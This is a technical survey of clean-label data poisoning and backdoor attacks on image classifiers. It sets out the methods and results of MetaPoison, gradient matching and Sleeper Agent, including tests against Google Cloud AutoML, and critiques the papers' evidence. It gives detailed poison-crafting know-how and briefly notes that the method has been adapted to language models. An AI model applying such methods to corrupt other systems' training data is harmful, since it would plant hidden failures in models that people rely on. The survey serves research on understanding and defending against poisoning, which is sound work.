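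Against a frozen extractor, poisons made from five views of the target succeeded on 49.56% of unseen views. This was over 16 points more than poisons made from a single view, which still succeeded on roughly a third. When all the layers were trained, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points.

With five views, every unseen picture is within 36 degrees of one the attacker used. The test also shrank the photographs from 376 by 250 pixels to 32 by 32, which removed much of the detail that distinguishes one picture from another. The experiment did not separately vary lighting, distance or background, which could change the features more than turning the car does.

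## MetaPoison: choosing poisons by simulating the victim's training

Feature collision and the two polytope attacks need a feature extractor that already exists when the attacker makes the poisons. A victim who trains from scratch has none, so the attacker has to predict how the poisons will affect the training run. This is the nested problem that those attacks avoided.

### The first attempt on a deep network

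Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, traced the effect of a poison back through a simulated training run. This normally requires storing the weights from every step, which takes too much memory for a large network. Their back-gradient method instead recovers the weights by running training in reverse, adding back each step that gradient descent had taken. They also cut the simulated run short, after 60 to 200 steps, so the estimated effect is approximate.

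Muñoz-González and colleagues used poisons with wrong labels, and most of their attacks aimed to raise the overall error. In a spam-filtering test with poisons making up 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network. They then attacked a deeper network, with more than 450,000 weights, that read handwritten digits. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images barely changed its error, whereas the same attack on a linear classifier raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks seem more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms, but called these experiments preliminary.

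The evidence for the 2017 conclusion was thin even then. It came from one small test on three digits, and in another test from the same study, on detecting ransomware, the small neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. The study also measured overall error, which targeted poisoning barely changes. When Huang and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to raise overall error, the error rose by only a few percentage points. The conclusion may therefore be right about indiscriminate attacks, although it turned out to be wrong about single targets.

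### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison simulates only two steps of the victim's training. It starts from a surrogate with weights θ₀ and trains it on a mixture of clean images and poisons:

> θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ₀)
>
> θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ₁)

It then calculates how the target's loss at θ₂ depends on each pixel of the poisons, and changes the pixels to lower that loss:

> X_p ← X_p − β∇L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ₂)

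The gradient in the last line is with respect to the pixels, α is the size of a training step and β the size of a change to the poisons. Differentiating the first line shows how the poisons affect the weights after one step:

> dθ₁/dX_p = −α · ∂(∇L_train)/∂X_p

This is the exact formula for simple classifiers with H⁻¹ replaced by the number α, so the attacker no longer has to work with an enormous matrix. But it shows her only the immediate effect of her poisons, and she has to hope that this effect accumulates over a full training run.

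In one attack, with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, the poisons' small effects accumulated over 200 epochs of training, and the victims misclassified the airplane. The loss L_adv is negative exactly when the target receives the adversarial label. Averaged over the surrogates, it fell from about 9 to about 4 in roughly the first 25 rounds of changes to the poisons and then levelled off, so two steps of training were not enough to change the airplane's label. The poisons nevertheless kept improving for up to 200 rounds. An attacker therefore can't judge her poisons from this loss and would have to train whole networks on them to find out how well they work.

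Simulating only one training step gave worse poisons. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Huang and colleagues argue that a short simulation limits numerical error and keeps the poisons from fitting one particular training run too closely. Their results justify using two steps to save computing time, but they don't show that a short simulation produces better poisons.

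### Surrogates at every stage of training

The poisons have to work whatever the victim's starting weights, and they will appear in batches throughout training. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogate networks at different stages, from barely trained to trained for about 24 epochs. In each round, it averages the target's loss over the surrogates and changes the poisons to lower that average. Every surrogate then trains for one more epoch on clean data. When a surrogate reaches the last stage, it restarts from new random weights.

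Averaging favours pixel changes that work on most of the surrogates, and these are more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen. The restarts serve the same purpose, because the poisons could otherwise be overfitted to a fixed set of 24 starting points.

Huang and colleagues found that success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. The restarts mattered less. The attack succeeded in 60% of training runs with them and 51% without them. If each figure comes from 100 runs, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence for restarting is much weaker than the evidence for averaging over surrogates.

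Huang and colleagues allowed the poisons to differ from their base images through the usual pixel change, with ε = 8, and through a recolouring, which replaces each colour in the picture with a similar one wherever it occurs. They limited the colour shift to 0.04 in each coordinate of the LUV colour space, while the inventors of the recolouring method had allowed 0.06. Because the recolouring comes on top of the pixel change, a poison can differ from its base image by more than ε = 8 suggests. In an attack on one bird, poisons made under much smaller limits (ε = 2 and a colour shift of 0.02) still had a noticeable effect.

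### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

To compare MetaPoison with feature collision, Huang and colleagues repeated Shafahi and colleagues' experiment in which the victim continues training all layers of a pretrained network. They switched off the recolouring and again gave the attacker the victim's exact starting network. With the target faintly overlaid on the poisons, MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisons (ρ = 0.05%), while feature collision had succeeded about 60% of the time with 50. Unlike feature collision, MetaPoison also worked without the overlay.

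Huang and colleagues plotted the features of only one successful attack. In that attack, the poisons did not lie near the target before training, or even among the images of the target's class. A defence that looks for training images surrounded by another class might therefore miss them, but a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that Huang and colleagues had not tested any such defence.

They then attacked victims that trained from scratch, which no earlier clean-label attack had poisoned. They made poisons from dog images to target ten bird images, and from frog images to target ten airplane images. For each target, they trained six networks with different random initial weights. With 500 poisons (ρ = 1%), the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. It fell most steeply between ρ = 1% and ρ = 0.1%, although some attacks still succeeded with five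 poisons. A single altered dog image occasionally worked against ResNet20, a 20-layer network, but this is weak evidence that the poison worked, because clean networks also mislabelled some of the birds. Feature collision never succeeded at any ρ.

For one target image, a bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks at each of three poison fractions. The attack always failed with no poisons and nearly always succeeded at ρ = 5%. At ρ = 0.5%, the attacker's loss hovered around zero, with some networks above and some below. Accuracy on other images was about 80% at all three fractions, and the training curves a victim would watch looked the same. Across the main experiments, accuracy fell noticeably only at ρ = 10%.

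At ρ = 10%, the poisons replace every dog in CIFAR-10's training set, which has 5,000 images of each class. Huang and colleagues made all 5,000 poisons together and used random subsets of them to test smaller values of ρ. Against one target bird, 500 poisons drawn from the larger set worked better than 500 made on their own. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more images to adjust makes the search easier. This result helps an attacker who can't control which of her poisons the victim collects.

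Plots of the features from one successful attack with 50 poisons suggest how the attack works. In the early layers, the poisoned dogs had features like those of the birds, and only in the last layer did their features group with those of the other dogs. The target bird's features moved with those of the poisoned dogs, from the birds to the dogs, during training. Shafahi and colleagues had described a similar movement in networks whose layers all keep training.

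### Victims that differ from the surrogates

Huang and colleagues also tried each of three architectures as surrogate and as victim, using dogs as poisons, birds as targets and ρ = 1%. ConvNetBN is a six-layer network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each batch. VGG13 has 13 layers and no batch normalisation.

| Surrogates | ConvNetBN as victim | ResNet20 as victim | VGG13 as victim |
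|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNetBN | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Poisons made on the victim's own architecture did not always work best. Against VGG13, poisons made on VGG13 did worst, while those made on either of the other networks succeeded at least 85% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation in the surrogates may keep poisons from overfitting. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would do best with ResNet20, whose poisons succeeded at least 72% of the time against every victim.

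Changes in the training settings lowered the success rate less. In tests on ConvNetBN with ten birds and 30 victims per bird, the attack succeeded 95% of the time when the victim used the same settings as the surrogates. Making the training steps ten times smaller lowered the rate to 83%, as did using batches of 16 images instead of 125. Adding a penalty on large weights lowered it only to 94%. Data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the training images, had the largest effect, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time.

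Huang and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation is standard practice on CIFAR-10, but they left it off in their main experiments. The 76% success rate with augmentation is therefore more relevant to an ordinary victim than the 95% without it, although the 76% comes from the architecture on which the attack worked best. They changed one setting at a time, so these tests don't show what happens when a victim uses both augmentation and an unfamiliar architecture.

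### Poisons from other classes

MetaPoison can use poisons of any class because it directly optimizes the target's loss, whereas a feature collision can only give the target the label that the poisons carry. This could be useful for a dataset such as ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1% of the images and may not provide enough poisons.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues altered 500 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 10% of the training set (ρ = 10%), and tried to make the network give a bird each of the nine wrong labels in turn. On average, 40–50% of the attacks succeeded. However, 500 of the 5,000 poisons always came from y_adv, the class the attacker wanted the network to predict, and 500 poisoned dog images alone had been enough to get birds classified as dogs in up to 90% of runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the other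 4,500 poisons contributed.

A second experiment used only poisons from the target's own class. It modelled someone who submits altered photographs of herself to a face-recognition system so that it will fail to recognise her later. With ρ = 10% and every training image of the target's class altered, the victims misclassified the target bird in all of 20 runs and the target airplane in 95%. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than a chosen label. Altering a whole class would be unrealistic for birds, but a person might well supply all the photographs that a system has of her.

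### The Google Cloud AutoML test

Google Cloud AutoML Vision was a commercial service that trained image classifiers. Customers uploaded labelled images, set a limit on training time and chose a grade of model based on how fast it had to respond. Google did not disclose the architecture or the training method.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 to Google Cloud, including poisoned dog images they had made earlier using ResNet20. They chose the option for accurate models on mobile devices and bought 1,000 "millinode-hours" of training, or one hour on one machine. They then deployed the trained model and recorded the label it gave the target bird. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten birds, and report success rates above 15% with as little as 0.5% of the training set poisoned, or 250 images. Accuracy on other images changed little.

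A rate of 15–20% over 20 runs means three or four successes, with a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points. Two of those successes could come from a single bird that AutoML would have labelled a dog even without the poisons. The result is good evidence that poisons can sometimes work against an unknown training process, but it shows only roughly how often. The rate is far below the 72–85% that poisons made on ResNet20 achieved against known architectures at ρ = 1%. Google's service may have enlarged or augmented the images, or started from a pretrained network, and any of these could have weakened the poisons.

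A NeurIPS reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper suggested that a victim could defeat an attack that succeeds about 20% of the time by training several models and having them vote. This would help if the attack succeeded on each bird in about one training run in five. If instead it always worked on two of the ten birds and never on the others, the models would agree on the wrong label for those two, and voting would not help. Two runs per bird are too few to tell these cases apart.

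The training service was real, but the researchers controlled almost everything around it. They uploaded the whole dataset themselves, so they didn't have to get poisons past anyone who collects or checks images. They also knew all the clean training data, which another reviewer considered unrealistic for an attacker, and they tested the exact picture the poisons were made for. No one relied on the resulting models, and the test did not involve any classifier that Google or another company had in use. The test most closely resembles a customer unknowingly uploading a poisoned public dataset.

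### The computing cost

Making 500 poisons against one target took about six hours on one graphics processor, or five if the attacker had already trained the surrogates. Excluding surrogate training, Huang and colleagues count 5,760 passes through a network for each poison (60 rounds × 24 surrogates × 2 simulated steps × 2 passes per step), compared with the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision.

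Each surrogate also trains for one epoch per round, for a total of 1,440 epochs, about seven times as many as in one victim's training run. Each epoch takes more compute as the training set grows. A reviewer asked how much compute the attack would need on ImageNet, but the only ImageNet images in the published experiments are the roughly 2,000 pictures of dogs and fish used in the earlier attacks.

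## Gradient matching and the first successes on full ImageNet

MetaPoison simulates training steps on clean images as well as poisons, so it needs more computation as the victim's dataset grows. Its five inventors and two colleagues soon developed gradient matching, which needs much less computation, and published it in *Witches' Brew*, with Jonas Geiping and Liam Fowl as first authors. They described it as the first attack to make modern networks misclassify a chosen image after training from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

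### Imitating the mislabelled copy

During training, a mislabelled copy of the target contributes the gradient of L_adv, which pushes the weights towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can look for correctly labelled poisons that contribute roughly the same gradient:

> ∇L_adv(θ) ≈ (1/P) Σ_i ∇L(p_i, y_adv; θ)

Here P is the number of poisons, p_i is the i-th poison, and the gradients are with respect to the weights of all layers. The poisons are images of class y_adv, so y_adv is their correct label.

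The lengths of these gradients change greatly during training, which makes an exact match impractical. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With g_adv for the target's gradient and g_p for the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attacker minimises

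> B = 1 − (g_adv · g_p) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_p‖)

The surrogate's weights stay fixed while she does this. She needs a trained network and the images she will alter, but she doesn't need to simulate training steps or know exactly what the other training data is.

When Geiping and colleagues matched the gradients' length as well as their direction, the success rate on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, fell from 91% to 61%. Matching both worked better on versions of the network with far fewer units per layer. Other researchers have since adapted the objective to language models, in *Winter Soldier* (2025), and to image search, in *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025), which adds a second term to the cosine.

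### An example with two weights

Suppose a classifier gives an input (u, v) the score s = θ₁u + θ₂v and the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of being a dog. Its weights (θ₁, θ₂) are (1, −1). The target is a bird at (1, 2), which has a score of −1. The classifier therefore gives it a 27% probability of being a dog, and its adversarial loss is 1.31.

For any image labelled "dog", the gradient of the loss is −(1 − probability) × (u, v), so the target's gradient with that label is −0.73 × (1, 2), or (−0.73, −1.46). A real dog at (2, −1) has a gradient perpendicular to the target's, so training on it leaves the target's score unchanged.

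Now suppose the attacker alters the dog so that it lies at (2, 1). The classifier still classifies it as a dog, with 73% probability. The altered dog's gradient is (−0.54, −0.27), and its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.8. One ordinary training step of size 0.5 on this poison changes the weights to (1.27, −0.87). The target's score rises to −0.46 and its adversarial loss falls to 0.95. After three steps the target's score is positive, so the classifier labels the bird a dog, even though it trained only on a correctly labelled dog at a different point from the target.

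Well-aligned poisons are not enough if the clean data outweigh them. A real bird at (0, 2), labelled "bird", has the gradient (0, 0.24). Adding one such bird to the training set lowers the cosine between the total gradient and the target's gradient from 0.8 to 0.5. With three such birds, the cosine is negative and the first step raises the adversarial loss.

In this classifier the gradient is a multiple of the input, so matching gradients is much like matching features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) makes the same point about transfer learning with a frozen extractor. When all the layers train, the gradient has an entry for every weight in the network, and a poison can match the gradient's direction without having features close to the target's.

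### The argument that alignment is enough

Geiping and colleagues support the attack with a proposition about gradient descent. Let γ be the angle between ∇L_adv and the gradient of the whole training loss, ∇L_train. Assume that L_adv is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most κ times the distance the weights move. After a training step of size α from θ to θ′,

> L_adv(θ′) ≤ L_adv(θ) − α ‖∇L_adv‖ ‖∇L_train‖ cos γ + α²κ ‖∇L_train‖²

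The second term on the right is the gain from alignment, and the last allows for the curvature of the loss. The gain is larger, and the adversarial loss falls, whenever

> ακ < cos γ · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L_train‖

The main text of the paper inverts this ratio of lengths, but the proof in its appendix gives it as written here. In the example with one poison and no clean birds, κ is 1.25, so the left side is about 0.6 and the right side about 2.2. If the victim takes small enough steps, every step where the cosine is positive will lower the adversarial loss.

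The second part of the proposition says that the gradient of L_adv shrinks to zero if L_adv can't fall without limit, the steps satisfy this condition, and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number. That doesn't follow without a further condition. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, with L_train = θ²/2 and L_adv = (θ + 10)². Starting from θ = 1, small training steps move the weight towards 0. Both gradients stay positive, so the cosine is always 1 and every step lowers L_adv. But training ends at θ = 0, where L_adv is still 100 and its gradient is 20. The proof doesn't rule out that the training gradient vanishes first and leaves the weights where they are. The classical theorem on which Geiping and colleagues based the proposition excludes this by requiring steps that are not too short.

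The attack could fail even if the gradient vanished, because the adversarial loss could level off before the target's label changes. The proposition also assumes that the victim computes the gradient on the whole training set at each step, whereas real victims use random batches and usually momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

Geiping and colleagues consider constant alignment the proposition's strongest assumption. It requires the gradient of all the training data to stay aligned at every set of weights the victim passes through, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient, and only at the surrogate's weights. Geiping and colleagues see reason for hope in the limiting case where pixel changes are unlimited. The best single poison is then the target itself, whose gradient matches at any weights.

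They also measured the alignment while a poisoned ResNet-18 trained. The cosine between the batch gradient and the adversarial gradient, averaged over each epoch, stayed positive throughout, whereas in a clean network it started positive and then turned negative. This supports the attack better than the proposition does, though it compares only one poisoned network with one clean one.

Most of the poisons may contribute little. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed on its own. In training from scratch, about 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons were enough, compared with about 90% of the poisons in transfer learning. They argue that small pixel changes can rarely make an image match a gradient with so many entries. They couldn't have tried every subset of the 500 poisons, so a smaller one might have worked.

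### Restarts, augmentation and ensembles

The attack starts with random changes to the chosen images and improves them over 250 steps, limiting each change to at most ε. Because the search can get stuck, Geiping and colleagues run it eight times from different random changes and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B. With 50 steps instead of 250, the success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 91% to 40%.

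Data augmentation was a larger obstacle. A poison's pixel changes may stop working when the victim shifts, crops or mirrors the picture. The attacker therefore applies similar random changes to the poisons at every step, and calculates how B, measured on the altered pictures, depends on the original pixels. At ρ = 1% and ε = 16, poisons made without this simulation always worked on victims that used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time on victims that did. Poisons made with it worked on victims that used augmentation 91.25% of the time.

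With an ensemble of eight surrogates and no simulated augmentation, the attack succeeded 78.75% of the time. Geiping and colleagues list this as a test on victims that did not augment their images, but they treat the ensemble as an alternative to simulated augmentation, which makes sense only if the victims did augment them. Simulating augmentation took less computation than training seven more networks. They used a single surrogate for ImageNet, where a large ensemble would need more computation than most attackers have.

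### Results on CIFAR-10

In their tests of MetaPoison on victims trained from scratch, Huang and colleagues had used mainly two pairs of classes. Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, each with its own pair of classes, target and base images, and trained eight new victims on each set of poisons. They trained the victims with augmentation, momentum and a penalty on large weights. In the following comparison, ρ is 1%. The first two rivals use the objectives of earlier attacks but run in the same framework, with simulated augmentation and a single surrogate.

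| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope's objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision's objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Full MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

The pixel bound ε was 32 for the six-layer network and 16 for ResNet-18, except that MetaPoison used 16 for both because it did worse at 32. Both bounds are well above the usual 8. On a common benchmark with ε = 8, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded in 45 of 100 trials against ResNet-18.

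The comparison somewhat disadvantages MetaPoison, because Huang and colleagues chose its settings for ε = 8 with an added recolouring. But the same people invented both attacks and had little reason to make the older one look bad. On ResNet-18, the gap between gradient matching and the two feature-based objectives is too large to be due to chance, even with ten cases. The poisons lowered accuracy on other images by only about 0.1 percentage points.

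One set of poisons could not easily work on several targets. With ρ still at 1%, the success rate per target was 65% for two targets and 36% for four. With 16 targets and ρ = 4%, it was 18%. Success also depends on which image is targeted. Xu and colleagues later attacked 100 airplane images with gradient matching and found that success varied widely among them. Gradient matching is still a standard test for training from scratch, and Han and colleagues used it for that purpose in 2026.

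### Results on ImageNet

Anyone can download networks already trained on ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't have to train a surrogate. Geiping and colleagues made poisons with a downloaded network and trained victims from random weights on the full dataset of more than a million images. With ρ = 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18. They also tried values of ρ from 0.01% to 0.1%. At ρ = 0.1% and ε = 16, they tested five architectures, including VGG16, MobileNet-v2 and ResNet50.

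These experiments again used ten random cases, such as an otter as the target and Labrador retrievers as poisons, but with only one victim model for each. The 80% success rate therefore represents eight successes out of ten, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The poison fractions are also large relative to the size of a class. All the poisons come from the class y_adv, and an average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images. An attacker with ρ = 0.1% therefore has to alter nearly every training image in that class, and one with ρ = 0.05% has to alter about half. Few attackers could change so much of an existing collection, though someone who supplies most of the pictures of an unusual subject might.

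Geiping and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly removing training images, both clean and poisoned, before the victim trained. The attack succeeded in all five runs when half the images were removed and in three of five when 70% were removed. When the surrogate had also seen only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four and three of five runs, respectively. Evidently not all the poisons have to reach the victim, but five runs are too few to show how quickly success declines as more images are removed.

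Making the ImageNet poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent on several. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days of processor time, some 3,000 times as long. They based this on a count of MetaPoison's work, which equals almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, and nobody ran it on ImageNet to check. On CIFAR-10, where an epoch is short, Huang and colleagues had needed only about six hours to make 500 poisons with MetaPoison. The four hours for ImageNet exclude the training of the surrogate, which someone else had already trained.

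### Google Cloud AutoML again

Geiping and colleagues repeated the test on Google's commercial training service with ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10. They uploaded nearly 950,000 images, with poisons made on ResNet-18 at ρ = 0.1%, and had the service train five models. They used only the otter and the Labradors, and raised ε to 32, four times the usual bound.

One of the five models labelled the otter a Labrador retriever, and the other four ranked that label among their five most probable. The success rate by the usual definition is 20%, measured on a single target. The top-five result is hard to interpret because Geiping and colleagues report no model trained on clean data, and such a model might also rank "Labrador retriever" fairly high for a picture of an otter, since both animals are brown and furry. The test shows that poisons can affect an unknown training process on a large dataset,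 but it gives almost no information about how often they succeed.

### Sleeper Agent and the retrained surrogate

Gradient matching works with any adversarial loss that has a gradient, so an attacker can aim at something other than a single target. In *Sleeper Agent* (2022), Souri, Fowl and colleagues used it for a hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker picks a source class, such as dogs, and a small coloured patch. L_adv is now the average loss over patched dog pictures, computed with the label "cat". The poisons are slightly altered cat pictures, and the attacker adds the patch only to the dog pictures she wants the trained network to misclassify. The attack success rate here is the share of patched source-class test images that the network assigns the adversarial label.

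An earlier hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues relied on feature collision. When Souri and colleagues tried it on three architectures trained from scratch, its average success rate was 4%, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent under the same limits.

They made two additions to gradient matching. They chose the base images with the largest gradients, which have the most influence on training, instead of choosing at random. They also paused the search for poisons several times to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data. A surrogate trained only on clean images has weights that the victim will never reach, and poisons can overfit to them. Retraining lets the attacker align the gradients again at weights closer to the victim's, which addresses part of the gap in the argument for gradient matching.

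On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, ρ = 1% and ε = 16, the success rate was 34% with neither base-image selection nor retraining. Selection alone raised it to 63%, retraining alone to 59%, and the two together to 85%. Most of the benefit came from the first four rounds of retraining, and the appendices to *Sleeper Agent* report a rate of 86% with eight. On ImageNet, with ρ = 0.05%, two rounds raised the rate from 22% to 44%. Gradient alignment, measured during the victim's training, was also much better with selection and retraining than without them.

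Retraining cancels much of the computation that gradient matching saves. Each round on ImageNet took 80 epochs, so an attacker who retrains twice does twice as much training as her victim. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 after four rounds of retraining still succeeded only about 30% of the time on two other architectures. Mixed ensembles that excluded the victim's architecture averaged 54% without any retraining, so variety among the surrogates seems to matter more than retraining when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network.

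Success on CIFAR-10 fell to 37% at ε = 8, and to 25% with 50 poisons instead of 500. Success also varied widely around the averages, depending on the pair of classes. In most trials with four rounds of retraining, more than 95% of patched images received the wrong label, while in others the attack largely failed. On ImageNet, the poisoned networks were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. Poisoning may not explain the whole difference, because the clean networks were probably ready-made and trained on a different schedule.

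Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that Sleeper Agent's success rate is just over 10% with 25 poisons. They tried to make small numbers of poisons more effective by generating new base images instead of choosing existing ones. An image generator, weakly steered by the gradient-matching objective, produces natural-looking pictures of the right class, and the usual attack then starts from those pictures. They report far higher success rates than before, including when the attacker can poison only a very small part of the training set.

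## The same attacks under common test conditions

Feature collision has a published success rate of 100%, gradient matching 90% and Convex Polytope around 50%. These rates don't show which attack is strongest, because the experiments used different victims, training methods and limits on the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four attacks in a single framework, changed the test conditions one at a time, and then built a benchmark with fixed conditions. One of the five researchers, Tom Goldstein, had helped invent feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching, so the group had little reason to make these attacks look weak.

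They gave industry's fear of poisoning as one reason for the work. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and asked each to pick the one attack on machine learning that would affect it most. Ten picked poisoning and six picked model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model. No other attack got more than four votes. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

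Schwarzschild and colleagues describe companies as "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats, but poisoning led by four votes among 28 organisations, which could easily be chance. Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. That attack was crude and public, unlike an attack on a single image. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, found that some poisoning and evasion does occur in practice.

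### Reproducing the published results

In the original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope, each success rate came from 30 or 50 trials, mostly on one or two pairs of classes, and always with the same pretrained networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting. In each trial they drew at random one of ten trained networks of the same architecture, a target, a class for the poisons and the base images. They otherwise kept close to the original experiments, and got these baseline rates:

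- **Feature collision, 92%.** The attacker overlaid the target at 30% opacity on 50 base images, and the small AlexNet then trained all its layers for 20 more epochs.
- **Convex Polytope, 88%.** The attacker made five poisons at ε = 25.5, and the victim trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images.
- **Clean-label backdoor, 86%.** In this attack by Turner and colleagues, the attacker first makes the base images harder to recognise and then adds a small patch, so that the network learns to rely on the patch. The test used 500 poisons with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and a narrow ResNet trained from scratch.
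- **Hidden-trigger backdoor, 69%.** The attacker made 800 poisons whose features match those of patched images, and the victim trained only the last layer of another AlexNet. The patch measured 8 by 8 pixels.

Feature collision did much better here than in the tests by Shafahi and colleagues, where 50 poisons succeeded about 60% of the time. The victims trained on the poisoned data for 20 epochs instead of ten, which may account for part of the difference. The test was also easier for Convex Polytope than its original tests were, because the attacker had the victim's exact feature extractor.

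Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested the original class pairs. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with frogs as poisons and airplanes as targets, against 92% for random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time with the original ships and frogs, against 88% for random pairs. The researchers concluded that success changes dramatically with the choice of classes, but these differences are smaller than that suggests. Both original pairs were slightly harder than average, so the inventors of these attacks had not picked easy classes.

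### One change at a time

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, after each separate change to the baseline. A dash marks a combination that Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
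| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 (baseline) | 80 | 18 |
| Extractor pretrained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| ε = 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Unknown network | 4 | 16 | 86 (baseline) | 2 |
| Mirrored target | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, ordinary batch-by-batch training) are much harder to poison, but only the Convex Polytope results support this. Once the victim used augmentation, feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD than with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The baseline for the hidden-trigger backdoor already used SGD and normalisation (rescaling pixel values before they enter the network), so the fall in the backdoor's success rate from 69% to 11% must come from augmentation.

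Even for Convex Polytope, the role of the optimiser is uncertain. The paper's list of trained networks includes no ResNet-18 pretrained with Adam, which leaves it unclear what changed between the 37% and the 12%. (The main text gives 19.09% instead of 12%, but 100 trials can't produce that figure.)

For the attacks on pretrained networks, Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation to the pretraining, which produced a different and better extractor. With augmentation and SGD, the small AlexNet's accuracy on clean images rose from 74% to 86%. An extractor trained on many shifted and mirrored images may be less sensitive to the small pixel changes that feature collision relies on. The clean-label backdoor's victim trained from scratch on augmented poisons. That attack probably failed because random cropping can cut off a patch in the lower right corner and mirroring can move it to the left.

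Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of the small AlexNet, which a real victim would be unlikely to choose. This was the attack's largest drop in the series.

In the baseline tests of the three attacks on pretrained networks, the victim's feature extractor had been pretrained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the victim then trained on. People who reuse an extractor normally have new data, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used ResNet-18 extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. The success rates of feature collision and both backdoors fell well below their baselines, and the researchers suggest that transfer learning on new data may be less vulnerable than the original tests implied.

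This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test changed the architecture as well as the data. Against ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded 4% of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor 18%. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, the rates were 16% and 25%, so changing the pretraining data seems to have helped the attacker when the architecture stayed the same. The difference was largest for Convex Polytope, which succeeded 12% of the time when the victim was pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and augmentation, and every time when the feature extractor was pretrained on CIFAR-100. An extractor that has never learned to separate frogs from ships may place their features closer together, making it easier for the features of poisoned ship images to surround those of a frog image.

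Some of the original "clean-label" poisons were visibly altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable and one of an airplane that Convex Polytope had covered in noise. When pixel changes were limited to ε = 8, the success rate of feature collision, which originally had no strict bound, fell to 7%, and that of the clean-label backdoor fell to 10%. Convex Polytope's rate fell by only 8 percentage points and the hidden-trigger backdoor's by 10. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so drops of this size could be due to chance.

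Feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor each succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network had a different architecture from the one used to make the poisons. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at 86% because its baseline test already used different architectures for attacker and victim. Convex Polytope was at a disadvantage because the attacker had only one surrogate network, while the original attack relied on 18 to reach unseen networks.

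Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on the exact target image by flipping it horizontally at test time, without changing the poisons. The success rate fell to 7% for feature collision and 40% for Convex Polytope. However, the baseline victims were trained without data augmentation, so they had not been trained to treat an image and its mirror image alike. Flipping the target might matter less against a victim trained with augmentation, though the poisons would also succeed less often on the original image.

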